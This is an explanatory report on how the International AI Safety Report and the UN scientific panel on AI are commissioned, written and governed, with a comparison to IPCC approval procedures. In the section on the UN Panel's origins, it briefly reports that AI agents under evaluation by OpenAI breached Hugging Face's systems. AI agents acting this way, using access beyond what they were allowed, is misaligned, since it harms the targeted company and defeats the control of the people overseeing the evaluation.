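# The legitimacy, accountability and use of government-commissioned scientific reports on AI

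## What is a government-commissioned scientific report on AI?

A government-commissioned scientific report on AI is a review of existing research on what AI systems can do, the risks they pose and ways to reduce those risks. Experts write it at the request of one or more governments or an international body. This kind of document is called a scientific assessment, a term also used in climate science and public health. The experts do no new research, but judge how reliable the published work is and summarise it for decision-makers who have little time to read it themselves.

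Two series of such reports matter most. The first is the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which grew out of a summit the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The second comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

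Governments ask for these reports because AI changes faster than the evidence about it. The latest full edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its citizens exposed to harm. An assessment cannot remove the dilemma, because it can draw only on existing evidence, but it can show a government how good that evidence is and where it is lacking.

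### Neighbouring kinds of document

Other official-looking documents on AI risk can easily be mistaken for an assessment, such as the results of a government's own test of a model. According to *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI limited the preview of its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" in the summer of 2026 because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The general release followed on 9 July. Such a test produces new data about a single product, and officials can act on the result at once. An assessment reviews existing research on the whole field, so there is no particular product for officials to hold back.

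A policy commission starts by asking what somebody ought to do. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI was one, and Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the UN Panel directly to one of the Advisory Body's recommendations. Unlike the Advisory Body, the Panel is not free to tell governments what to do.

Finally, companies write about the safety of their own products. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025, which describes how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example. The company knows more about its model than any outsider, but it also has a product to sell. Assessments still rely on such documents, and their writers take comments from the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the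 industry reviewers of the 2026 Safety Report.

### How the two series began

At Bletchley Park, 29 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The summit's chair set out the terms on 2 November 2023 in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Britain commissioned Bengio and agreed to provide the Secretariat, the staff who organise the report's production. The participating countries would send representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel. The writers were to summarise the best existing research "rather than producing new material" and make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

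An interim report followed on 17 May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. By then its subject was "general-purpose AI", systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* openly sets out disagreements among experts, for example over how fast capabilities would advance and whether humanity could lose control of AI with catastrophic results. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025 and was presented at the Paris summit that February. It covered what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and the techniques that exist to address them. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the page that accompanied publication, states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Because that government commissioned the report, its assurance is only as credible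 as the rules under which the report was drafted.

A yearly edition soon proved too slow, so shorter papers called "Key Updates" appeared between editions, on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The October update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and explained that significant changes in the field can happen within months or even weeks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). The November update, which Bengio introduced, covered technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. It narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy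 and copyright. One stated reason was to complement the work of the UN Panel.

The UN General Assembly had already decided in principle to create the UN Panel in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. It set out the details in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025) sets three-year terms for members, who serve in a personal capacity. It allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation, and excludes military AI from the panel's remit. The members are to produce one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs as they see fit. The summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that the members may inform a policy choice without recommending a particular option.

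Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as a strong signal, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The consensus ended less than six months later, on 12 February 2026, when the 40 names came before the Assembly and the United States, which objected to the whole undertaking, asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against (Paraguay and the United States), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee.

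The members first met in March and elected Bengio, who already chaired the Safety Report, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as Co-Chairs. On 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report and said its first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. Governments received the preliminary report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that the same resolution created. Two thematic briefs have followed. The first, announced in the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is about a breach of the company Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The second, from 22 November, advises that countries can adapt openly available models or build narrower ones instead of relying on frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *Frontier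 models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

Like Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are involved in both projects, as members of the UN Panel and senior advisers to the Safety Report. Agreement between the two projects is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Only some assessments change what governments do. The usual vocabulary for explaining why comes from researchers at Harvard and elsewhere who studied environmental science and its users. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) developed it at length, and a shorter journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), made it widely known.

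Salience is how far a report answers questions that decision-makers face. This depends partly on timing and scale. A farmer, for example, needs to know when rain will come as well as how much will fall. Credibility is how far people believe the evidence and reasoning to be sound. Most users cannot check this themselves, so they judge "by proxy", from the names on the cover, the organisations involved and how the work was done. Legitimacy is how far people regard the process behind the report as fair, unbiased and respectful of those it affects.

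All of these are judgements by an audience, and audiences can disagree. Cash and colleagues imagine state officials who trust a survey of an underground water reserve because the state's best geologists carried it out and other scientists reviewed it. Local landowners distrust it because they think the geologists do not understand local conditions.

The framework's central claim is that a report must have a minimum of each quality in the eyes of several audiences at once, and that more of one quality does not make up for too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on salience because its main intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions its authors had chosen. They largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the climate panel) faced doubts about its legitimacy in its early years, when participants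 from developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were taking part.

Suppose that five wealthy countries commission a report on AI software that decides who gets a bank loan. The authors are first-rate, reviewers find no serious error, and the report comes out a month before central banks around the world have to write rules on such software. The report is credible and salient, but every author comes from one of the five countries. Nobody asked regulators in Kenya or Indonesia what they needed to know, though the same software judges people there who have never had a bank account. Those regulators might accept every number in the report and still refuse to base their rules on it, because they had no say in which numbers were collected.

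Inviting thirty finance ministries to send advisers would increase the report's legitimacy. But its credibility may well fall, since a sceptical reader will wonder which sentences the ministries softened. Its salience may fall too if everybody's extra topics push the lending rules to the back of the report. Excluding the ministries again would remove that suspicion, but the report would lose the people who knew what the rule-writers had to settle. Cash and colleagues found tensions of this kind across their cases.

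They also found that wider participation can improve a report on every count at once. The Kenyan regulators, for example, might bring data that correct a mistake in the report's analysis. Something similar happened in south-west Nebraska, where farmers and state water managers chose the questions for a computer model of the local aquifer, government scientists built it under peer review, and local technicians supplied the well measurements. The tension is a risk of wider participation that good organisation can reduce.

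The framework is based on earlier literature, workshops and case studies of water, El Niño forecasting, crop research and fisheries. It includes no way to measure where a threshold lies, and the paper presenting it acknowledges that no formula for the balance was found. The framework is more useful for showing a report's sponsors what to worry about than for predicting whether a given report will succeed. It has also been used well beyond the environment. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* adopts it under the names quality, relevance and legitimacy.

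Diplomats use the words more loosely. After the February 2026 vote, Britain's delegate listed independence, scientific rigour, integrity and the ability to reflect diverse perspectives as parts of the UN Panel's "legitimacy". Under the definitions above, rigour belongs to credibility. The distinction matters in practice because a panel can improve its geographical balance without improving its science. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, keeps legitimacy and credibility separate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence for their work to be credible.

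### Accountability

Legitimacy depends on what people think of a process. Accountability is the duty of an author or a body to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences if the explanation is poor.

Cash and colleagues describe a small institution that meets each criterion, the Pacific ENSO Applications Center, which forecasts the local effects of El Niño for Hawaii, Guam and other islands. The Center is accountable to both its US funding agency and the island managers who use its forecasts. The agency controls the contracts that fund it, and the managers can stop working with it if its products aren't useful to them.

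Authors who publish their conflicts of interest and answer every critic are being open, but they are accountable only if someone can act on a bad answer. However, anyone who can punish authors can also pressure them, so strengthening accountability to governments may weaken the independence that makes the science believable.

### What government backing commits a government to

Government backing means any official support for a report, whether minor or substantial. The November 2025 press notice for the Safety Report described it as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". The notice for the next edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), more carefully attributes the backing to an Expert Advisory Panel with nominees from those countries and organisations. Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries, the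 EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development as nominators, but not the United States. They add that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

| Form of backing | What it commits a government to | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Giving the authors a mandate and, as a rule, staff and a place to publish | Whether it accepts the findings | The UK government commissioned Bengio in 2023 |
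| Funding | Paying, in money or in kind | Everything about the content | The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks Germany, Japan and Spain, and one private donor |
| Nominating | Putting a person forward as competent | What that person goes on to write or advise | Bengio and colleagues list the nominating countries |
| Commenting | Reading a draft, through its adviser, and offering corrections | Whether the authors take the advice, and whether the government agrees with the result | The Expert Advisory Panel gave "technical feedback only" |
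| Approving | Accepting the wording as a fair account of the evidence | Which policy to adopt | Line-by-line approval, in which governments agree every sentence of a summary before publication, as at the climate panel; neither AI report uses it |
| Endorsing | Public support for a report or its findings, which is awkward to take back | Any legal duty to act | A joint declaration in which states affirm a report's conclusions |
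| Taking note | Acknowledging that a document exists | Any opinion of it, good or bad | The United Nations records that the Assembly took note of letters about three members' overdue payments |

Most of the backing for the two AI reports belongs in the upper half of the table. In February 2026, 117 states voted for a list of names for the UN Panel, almost five months before any text existed. The findings that followed are "not subject to UN review or approval".

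It is harder to tell whether praise from officials counts as endorsement. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI each wrote a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report. The British minister called it "an essential tool" for policymakers, and the Indian minister singled out model evaluations and "if-then" safety commitments, which are promises by developers to take set precautions once a model reaches a set capability. Both forewords come close to endorsement, but neither commits a government to any finding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on the day the UN Panel released its preliminary report, urging all leaders to use the evidence "to act together, and without delay". However, that report opens with a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the United Nations.

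## How are the two main international reports written, and who has the last word?

In both series, the experts decide what the final text contains, not the governments that commissioned the reports. The Safety Report's Chair settles disputes under written rules. The UN Panel's 40 members must reach a "broad consensus", and they appear not to have published any rule for what happens when they cannot.

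### The Safety Report's rules

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published three months after the Bletchley summit, sets out the procedure for the Safety Report. The Chair is responsible for the report from start to finish. He appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, sets the scope and makes the final decision on content, "including wording in the final version".

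Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit can nominate a member, and so can the UN. The panel meets at least twice for each report, with the Chair presiding, and comments on the drafts. The Secretariat recruits the writers, convenes the panel, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

Suppose a draft states that freely downloadable models already make a certain kind of cyberattack easier, and Chile's nominee thinks the evidence is too weak. The nominee raises the point at a meeting, and the Secretariat collects it with everyone else's. The Chair and the Secretariat then try to get the advisers to agree, perhaps by adding that the finding comes only from laboratory tests. If that fails, the Chair decides. The nominee later sees a near-final version and, if still unhappy, may have the objection noted in a footnote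 or an appendix. Neither Chile nor all the nominating governments together can remove the sentence at any point.

The British government has no vote on the text either. But its staff sort the objections before the Chair decides on them, and they advise him on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the report suit a policy audience. The rules call the Secretariat's tasks "administrative", but this work gives the staff more influence than that word suggests.

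Two other provisions leave a good deal to judgement. Because the field moves quickly, the writers may cite work that has not been peer-reviewed, provided it is "high-quality", a term the rules do not define. The process must also be open to the public, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". The rules do not specify who may invoke that exception, or whether readers would be told when someone does.

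### What changed by the 2026 edition

The rules on who does what covered only the first report, in its interim and full versions, and called for a review before any further one. There is little public evidence that Britain carried out that review. The UK government web page that hosts the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), logs only one change since they first appeared, a new list of advisers on 4 July 2025. The second edition's opening pages are the best guide to the procedure behind it.

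Bengio and colleagues describe a larger operation there. More than 30 people wrote the text, under two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers considered all the comments and used them "where appropriate". A government's nominee on the panel therefore has no more power over the wording than a reviewer from a university or a company.

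The Secretariat has also changed. Nine of its 14 members work for the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, and the other five work for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Britain still owns the report's copyright, though the licence lets others reuse the text.

The 2024 rules give the Chair final authority over content. According to the 2026 edition, the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under his leadership, while he keeps "ultimate responsibility". These accounts are compatible if the writers normally settle the text among themselves and the Chair steps in only when they can't. It is less clear who would prevail if the Chair disagreed with most of his writers, though under the 2024 wording he would.

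A third edition is not guaranteed. The 2024 rules provided for a single report and for the Secretariat to "explore options" for what might follow. The series has already continued beyond that one report, but the rules don't commit Britain or anyone else to continuing it, and they don't give it a permanent host institution.

### Dissent and the disclaimer

Under the 2024 rules, only members of the Expert Advisory Panel have the right to a footnote. Writers and senior advisers who lose an argument have no such right, although the writers are closest to the evidence.

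The contents page of the 2026 edition lists a conclusion, a glossary and references, but no appendix of differing views, so any formal objection would have to be in a footnote. The lack of an appendix is weak evidence that the advisers agreed, because some who disagreed may have got the change they wanted, and others may have thought a public objection was not worth the trouble.

A general disclaimer partly takes the place of recorded dissent. Under it, the report need not represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the supporting governments. A government can therefore support the report without agreeing with all of it. China and Ukraine both nominated advisers to the 2026 edition, and neither has to defend the report's content on state-backed cyberattacks. Without the disclaimer, foreign ministries would have a reason to check every sentence before they let a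 nominee's name appear, which would come close to government approval of the text.

The disclaimer covers even the Chair, who has the last word on the wording. He can be responsible for the text without believing all of it, because anyone who edits a survey of a divided field has to include findings he doubts, and the rules require the report to set out where experts disagree and why. The drawback is that readers cannot tell from the text which findings a particular government or expert accepts.

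### How the UN chose its 40 experts

Under UN General Assembly Resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 members, whom the Assembly appoints. The criteria are expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary outlook, and balance by region and gender. The Secretary-General must also give "due consideration" to governments' nominees and may not pick UN employees.

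The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO reviewed the applications, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. About one in 65 applicants made the list of 19 women and 21 men, who came from all five UN regional groups.

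The US delegate complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them. The complaint has some merit, because the FAQ repeats the criteria but does not explain how the reviewers weighed them or why one candidate was chosen over another. The weighing matters because the criteria conflict. A list of the 40 most cited AI researchers would probably lack regional balance, so somebody had to decide how much expertise to give up for it.

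The Assembly then voted on the list of 40 names as a whole. Ukraine objected to one name and abstained. Governments could in principle have rejected the list, but they could not vote to remove one person from it.

Members serve in a personal capacity. According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, each has the legal status of a UN "expert on mission" and has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Under the resolution, they also elect their own leaders: two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three Vice-Chairs.

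### The fight over a link to governments

Once the Assembly has appointed the members, the resolution gives governments no part in writing or approving the text. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of developing countries, describes the negotiations in a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. His bloc argued for a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the Panel on administration and governance, and wanted governments to have more say in nominating the experts. The countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for governments to influence the Panel. The two camps agreed much more readily that the Panel should be independent of the big technology companies.

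There are reasonable arguments for both positions. Oweke warns that complete isolation from governments can make findings irrelevant to policymakers. But governments that give guidance on administration can end up guiding the content too, since whoever decides what the experts work on, and with what staff, affects what they find.

Oweke was a party to these talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led, and the successive drafts survive. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which collected ideas from the first consultations, proposed in February 2025 that a selection committee oversee the choice of experts. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, summarises the next text, from March, in its *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Under that text, the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run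 the work, and the Assembly would elect a further 40 members to contribute to it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council of 40 member states above a smaller committee of technical experts, to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy.

The link was strongest in the draft of 15 May, which CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) summarises. The draft provided for a "Plenary on AI", a body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give the Panel input. The Plenary would also elect half of a 20-person committee that would appoint the experts.

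Less than three weeks later, the draft that reached the UN General Assembly in early June no longer included the Plenary or the committee. Under this draft, the Secretary-General would recommend a "closed list" of 40 names, and governments would have only one meeting a year to give their views. Some groups outside government were also unhappy with the direction of the talks. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) credited the May text with important improvements, but warned on 17 June of "serious concerns" about whether the new bodies would be transparent, effective and based on human rights.

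Later drafts included small concessions. The next version before the UN General Assembly allowed up to two meetings a year, limited each nationality to two members, and required the disclosure of interests, which the earlier text had only encouraged. The July version removed any mention of government nominations and replaced the limit on nationalities with a limit on affiliations. The final resolution has both limits and restores "due consideration" for governments' candidates.

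These texts support Oweke's account of what was in dispute. They do not show which delegation asked for which change, so his account is our main evidence for the division between North and South. It is clearer that governments that wanted influence gained some over the membership but none over the text.

The same disagreement explains why the resolution does not specify how the Panel should draft, take decisions or handle objections, or who should write the rules on these things. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". The climate panel has a plenary of governments that decides such matters, but the AI Panel has none, so the task fell to its experts.

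### The dispute over the Secretariat

Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN. Several UN bodies have overlapping mandates on AI and compete for a shrinking pool of donations. Oweke describes them lobbying governments to strengthen their own mandates at each other's expense, and giving advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments therefore wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics. They were unwilling to give this work to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on all the bodies in the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI.

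The drafts also moved away from naming an office. The March text listed the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the ITU and UNESCO as sources of staff. The early June text referred only to "UN system-wide capacities", and later versions added the Working Group.

The final arrangement looks much like the March draft. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, headed by Amandeep Gill, coordinates the Secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The same three bodies had reviewed the applications. The resolution permits this because it asks the Secretary-General only for "appropriate" support from across the UN system, including the Working Group. But if Oweke describes their wishes correctly, governments did not get the Secretariat they wanted.

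The Secretariat's work goes beyond logistics. The FAQ includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel" among its tasks, but says that the Secretariat does not direct the science. For the preliminary report, the staff included nine rapporteurs from five UN bodies and three people who helped with editing and drafting. Those three came from the United Nations University. They reported to the Panel on the substance and language of the text, and to their university on administrative matters. This seems a sensible precaution, since whoever drafts a paragraph gets the first chance to decide what it will contain.

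### What "broad consensus" means

The 40 members had about four months from their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, to the release of the preliminary report. They met in person for three days and online more than 60 times, with the Co-Chairs presiding. The report's account of this process mentions no outside review of the draft and leaves wider consultation with external experts for later. Drafts of the Safety Report, by contrast, go to several groups of outside readers.

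The Panel "exercised full discretion" over the content, which represents "a broad consensus among its members". Under the disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point, and the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

So a finding can stay in the report even if some members reject it, but it is unclear how many can object before it must be removed. If six of the 40 members thought the evidence for the sentence about cyberattacks was too weak, the others might soften the sentence until all 40 could accept it, or they might keep it and rely on the disclaimer. In either case, readers couldn't tell from the sentence whether anyone had objected.

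A rule of unanimity would let any one member block a finding, a clear risk in a group drawn from 37 countries, including China, Russia, Ukraine's allies and the United States. But a looser standard gives readers less information. The Panel describes its task as documenting both "consensus and disagreements" in science, and it does so for the research literature. For instance, it reports that economists' forecasts differ on whether AI's gains in single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. It does not disclose where its own members stand on such questions.

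### Where governments still have a say

Governments have more control over the Panel's subject than over its findings. The resolution excludes military AI, and the members interpret this exclusion strictly. The preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons and the malicious military use of chemical and biological technologies, but it discusses the danger that terrorists or other private groups might use AI to make a biological weapon. This dividing line is awkward because the same model could help both a private group and a state laboratory, and the Panel may assess only the first danger. For the Safety Report, the Chair decides the scope.

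Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI choose their own topics within the non-military field. They planned thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, among other subjects, but left room for unplanned topics. The first brief was on one of these, the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" in September, while world leaders were gathering in New York. Briefs are meant to be published quickly, though Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue of May 2027, according to the web page for the 2026 edition, the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

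The members have also offered governments some renewed influence over their work. They promise to take account of the Global Dialogue's outcomes and say they are "ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", though the resolution contains no procedure for setting such tasks. If governments accept, they may get something like the guidance that the developing countries asked for in 2025, but through the members' invitation and without a vote.

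Governments cannot edit the Panel's reports, but their strongest power is that they can redesign or close the Panel itself. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at the session that opens in 2027.

### Has the Panel published its procedures?

On the day the members were appointed, Britain's delegate urged them to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the result, according to the United Nations' account of the meeting. A few weeks later Secretary-General Guterres told the members that they would set their own working methods, according to a news report on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

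The Panel appears not to have published its working methods, though it must have settled on some, since it has already produced a preliminary report. In answer to how the Panel protects its integrity and independence, the FAQ says that members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests. The preliminary report's account of the process covers the number and kind of meetings. Neither document mentions written procedures, nor does the press notice for the September brief.

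Written procedures could settle what the disclaimer leaves open, such as how many objections it takes to remove a finding and whether members who lose a dispute can have their dissent printed. The Safety Report's rules are short and vague in places, but they show who decides and what a dissenter may ask for.

### The two procedures compared

| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Britain commissioned the Chair, who appoints the writers and senior advisers. Governments and international bodies nominate the Expert Advisory Panel. | The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts and the General Assembly appoints them. The members elect the Co-Chairs. |
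| Who pays | Britain provides the Secretariat, now together with Mila. | The UN provides staff from existing resources. Governments and a private donor make voluntary contributions. |
| Who can change the text | The writers, and in a dispute the Chair. Government nominees can only comment. | The 40 members. Neither the UN nor any government reviews or approves the findings. |
| How dissent is recorded | Under the 2024 rules a government nominee may have an objection noted in a footnote or appendix. The 2026 edition has no appendix for this. | A disclaimer states that members need not endorse every point. The Panel has no published procedure for individual dissent. |

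## What can AI reports take from the climate panel, and what does speed cost?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988, is often the model for proposals about AI. Governments approve part of every IPCC report, but not the text of either AI report. The IPCC's procedure commits governments to the findings. It also takes years, and AI policymakers can rarely wait that long.

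### How the IPCC writes a report

The member governments meet about twice a year and decide by consensus. At the start of each cycle, they agree on what the reports will cover. There are three main reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (limiting climate change, chiefly by cutting emissions). A synthesis report then summarises all three (Keating, 2026, *Q&A*). Even the outlines can be hard to agree on. The meeting that settled them for the current cycle ended more than 30 hours late, according to IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines no decision on delivery timeline*.

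Governments and research organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses the authors for their expertise while balancing region, gender and discipline. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the authors then reach agreement by meeting repeatedly and arguing, without voting. They express any remaining doubt in a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

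Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments comment once more on the final draft of the summary. The authors have to answer the comments, and the IPCC publishes both. Governments want plenty of time for this. Third World Network reports that in the current cycle, India and its allies have asked for at least three months to review the final drafts of two of the reports, and at least two more months to prepare for the meeting that approves them.

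At that meeting, delegates go through the summary for policymakers one sentence at a time, with the lead authors in the room. A sentence goes in once no government objects. Governments accept the underlying chapters of each report as a whole and leave the text to the authors.

Suppose the draft summary states that coal subsidies raise emissions, and one delegation wants "raise" changed to "may raise". The authors check the chapter and, if the evidence there is strong, refuse the change because the summary has to agree with the chapters. They might offer to add a clause on how the effect varies between countries. If the delegation still objects, the chair sends the sentence to a small group to work on overnight. The rules would allow the meeting to record the objection and move on, but the habit of consensus is strong, and the easiest solution is to drop the sentence. The authors can't prevent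 that, even when the sentence is accurate, and the finding then appears only in a chapter that few ministers will read.

### What approval buys

The argument for approval is that a government whose delegates agreed to a sentence, even without getting every change they wanted, can't easily dismiss it later as bad science or someone else's propaganda. When its negotiators next meet their counterparts, they start from a text they have all accepted.

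Approval also makes governments read the summary, because their delegates have to negotiate its text. Under the Safety Report's disclaimer, a government can support the report without any of its officials reading it in full. Delegates also add text as well as cutting it. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared successive drafts and found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer.

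This kind of ownership binds only the government that took part. A successor elected on a promise to ignore the science can still do so, though it will have to explain what its own officials missed.

### The figures that governments removed in 2014

The best-known example used to argue against government approval is from April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's mitigation report. The draft contained figures that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had grown. Several developing countries objected. The 1992 climate convention gives developed countries heavier duties than everyone else, and grouping by income would have put fast-growing economies such as China in a category of their own a year before the Paris negotiations. Governments removed the figures from the summary, but the data stayed in the underlying report.

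Delegates also cut text. Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described the session in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). The delegates in his working group would accept the section on that subject only after removing everything that made any one government uncomfortable, which was almost three-quarters of it.

In *Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), who had also worked on the report, give reason to doubt that this was a case of politics defeating science. No way of grouping countries is neutral. They can be sorted by income, region, emissions per person or treaty duties, and each choice makes somebody look responsible. The delegates who objected had noticed a real problem with the figures, but leaving readers with no grouping was still a loss, and two groupings might have served them better.

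Delegates would find just as much to object to in a summary about AI. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China. The panel's members could publish those figures without either government's approval. Under line-by-line approval, they would have needed the agreement of both, and of every other government that objected to how small a share was left for the rest of the world.

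### Do IPCC findings lean cautious?

A second charge against the IPCC is that a text everyone can accept will understate the danger. There is some evidence of understatement. *Climate Change Prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed earlier projections and concluded that scientists had underpredicted several effects of warming, particularly in the IPCC's reports on physical science. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that temperatures had risen about as fast as the IPCC projected, but that sea level was rising faster, by 3.2 millimetres a year against a central projection of 2.

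The evidence that government approval causes this caution is much weaker. Brysse and colleagues attribute it mainly to scientists' own norms of restraint and objectivity. The 2007 sea-level projections left out part of what the ice sheets might contribute because scientists could not yet quantify it. They made that decision in the chapters, which governments do not edit, so removing government approval would not have changed it.

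AI reports may therefore be cautious even without line-by-line approval. The UN Panel's members observe that AI is already outpacing earlier expert assessments, which line-by-line approval cannot explain. A group of 40 people looking for "broad consensus" will often settle on wording mild enough for its most doubtful members to accept, whoever appointed them.

### Six failures to agree on a date

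The most damaging current evidence against the IPCC's model is that governments have not agreed on a full publication schedule for its next reports. In January 2024 they agreed to publish the next synthesis report in 2029, but not when to publish the three main reports that precede it. They have now failed to settle this at six meetings in a row, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

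Most governments want all three reports in time for the second "global stocktake", a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a climate summit in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among those pushing hardest for a later date, and Climate Analytics (2025) also lists China and South Africa as opponents of the earlier schedule. According to The Star's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026), opponents argue that developing countries need longer to review the drafts, and that a 2029 release would leave room for more research by scholars in those countries. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so meeting the stocktake deadline would give them less than three years, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, calls unprecedented.

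These arguments have merit, since a rushed review favours ministries with large staffs. But the least developed countries and small island states, which have the smallest staffs, oppose a slower schedule. They and their allies argue that targeted help does more for inclusion than delay, and they want the science in time to use it.

After almost three years of talks, delegates in Addis Ababa had four options for the timetable but could not agree on one. The earliest would deliver the mitigation report in September 2028 and the latest in July 2029, only ten months apart. The delegates also failed to agree on a budget, which put the IPCC's work in 2027 at risk. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the meeting.

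Governments met again online in early December and agreed the 2027 budget, but they put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had warned that all three reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. By that estimate, it is already too late for all three to be ready for the stocktake. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, called the IPCC's announcement of the deal "optimistic", even "misleading".

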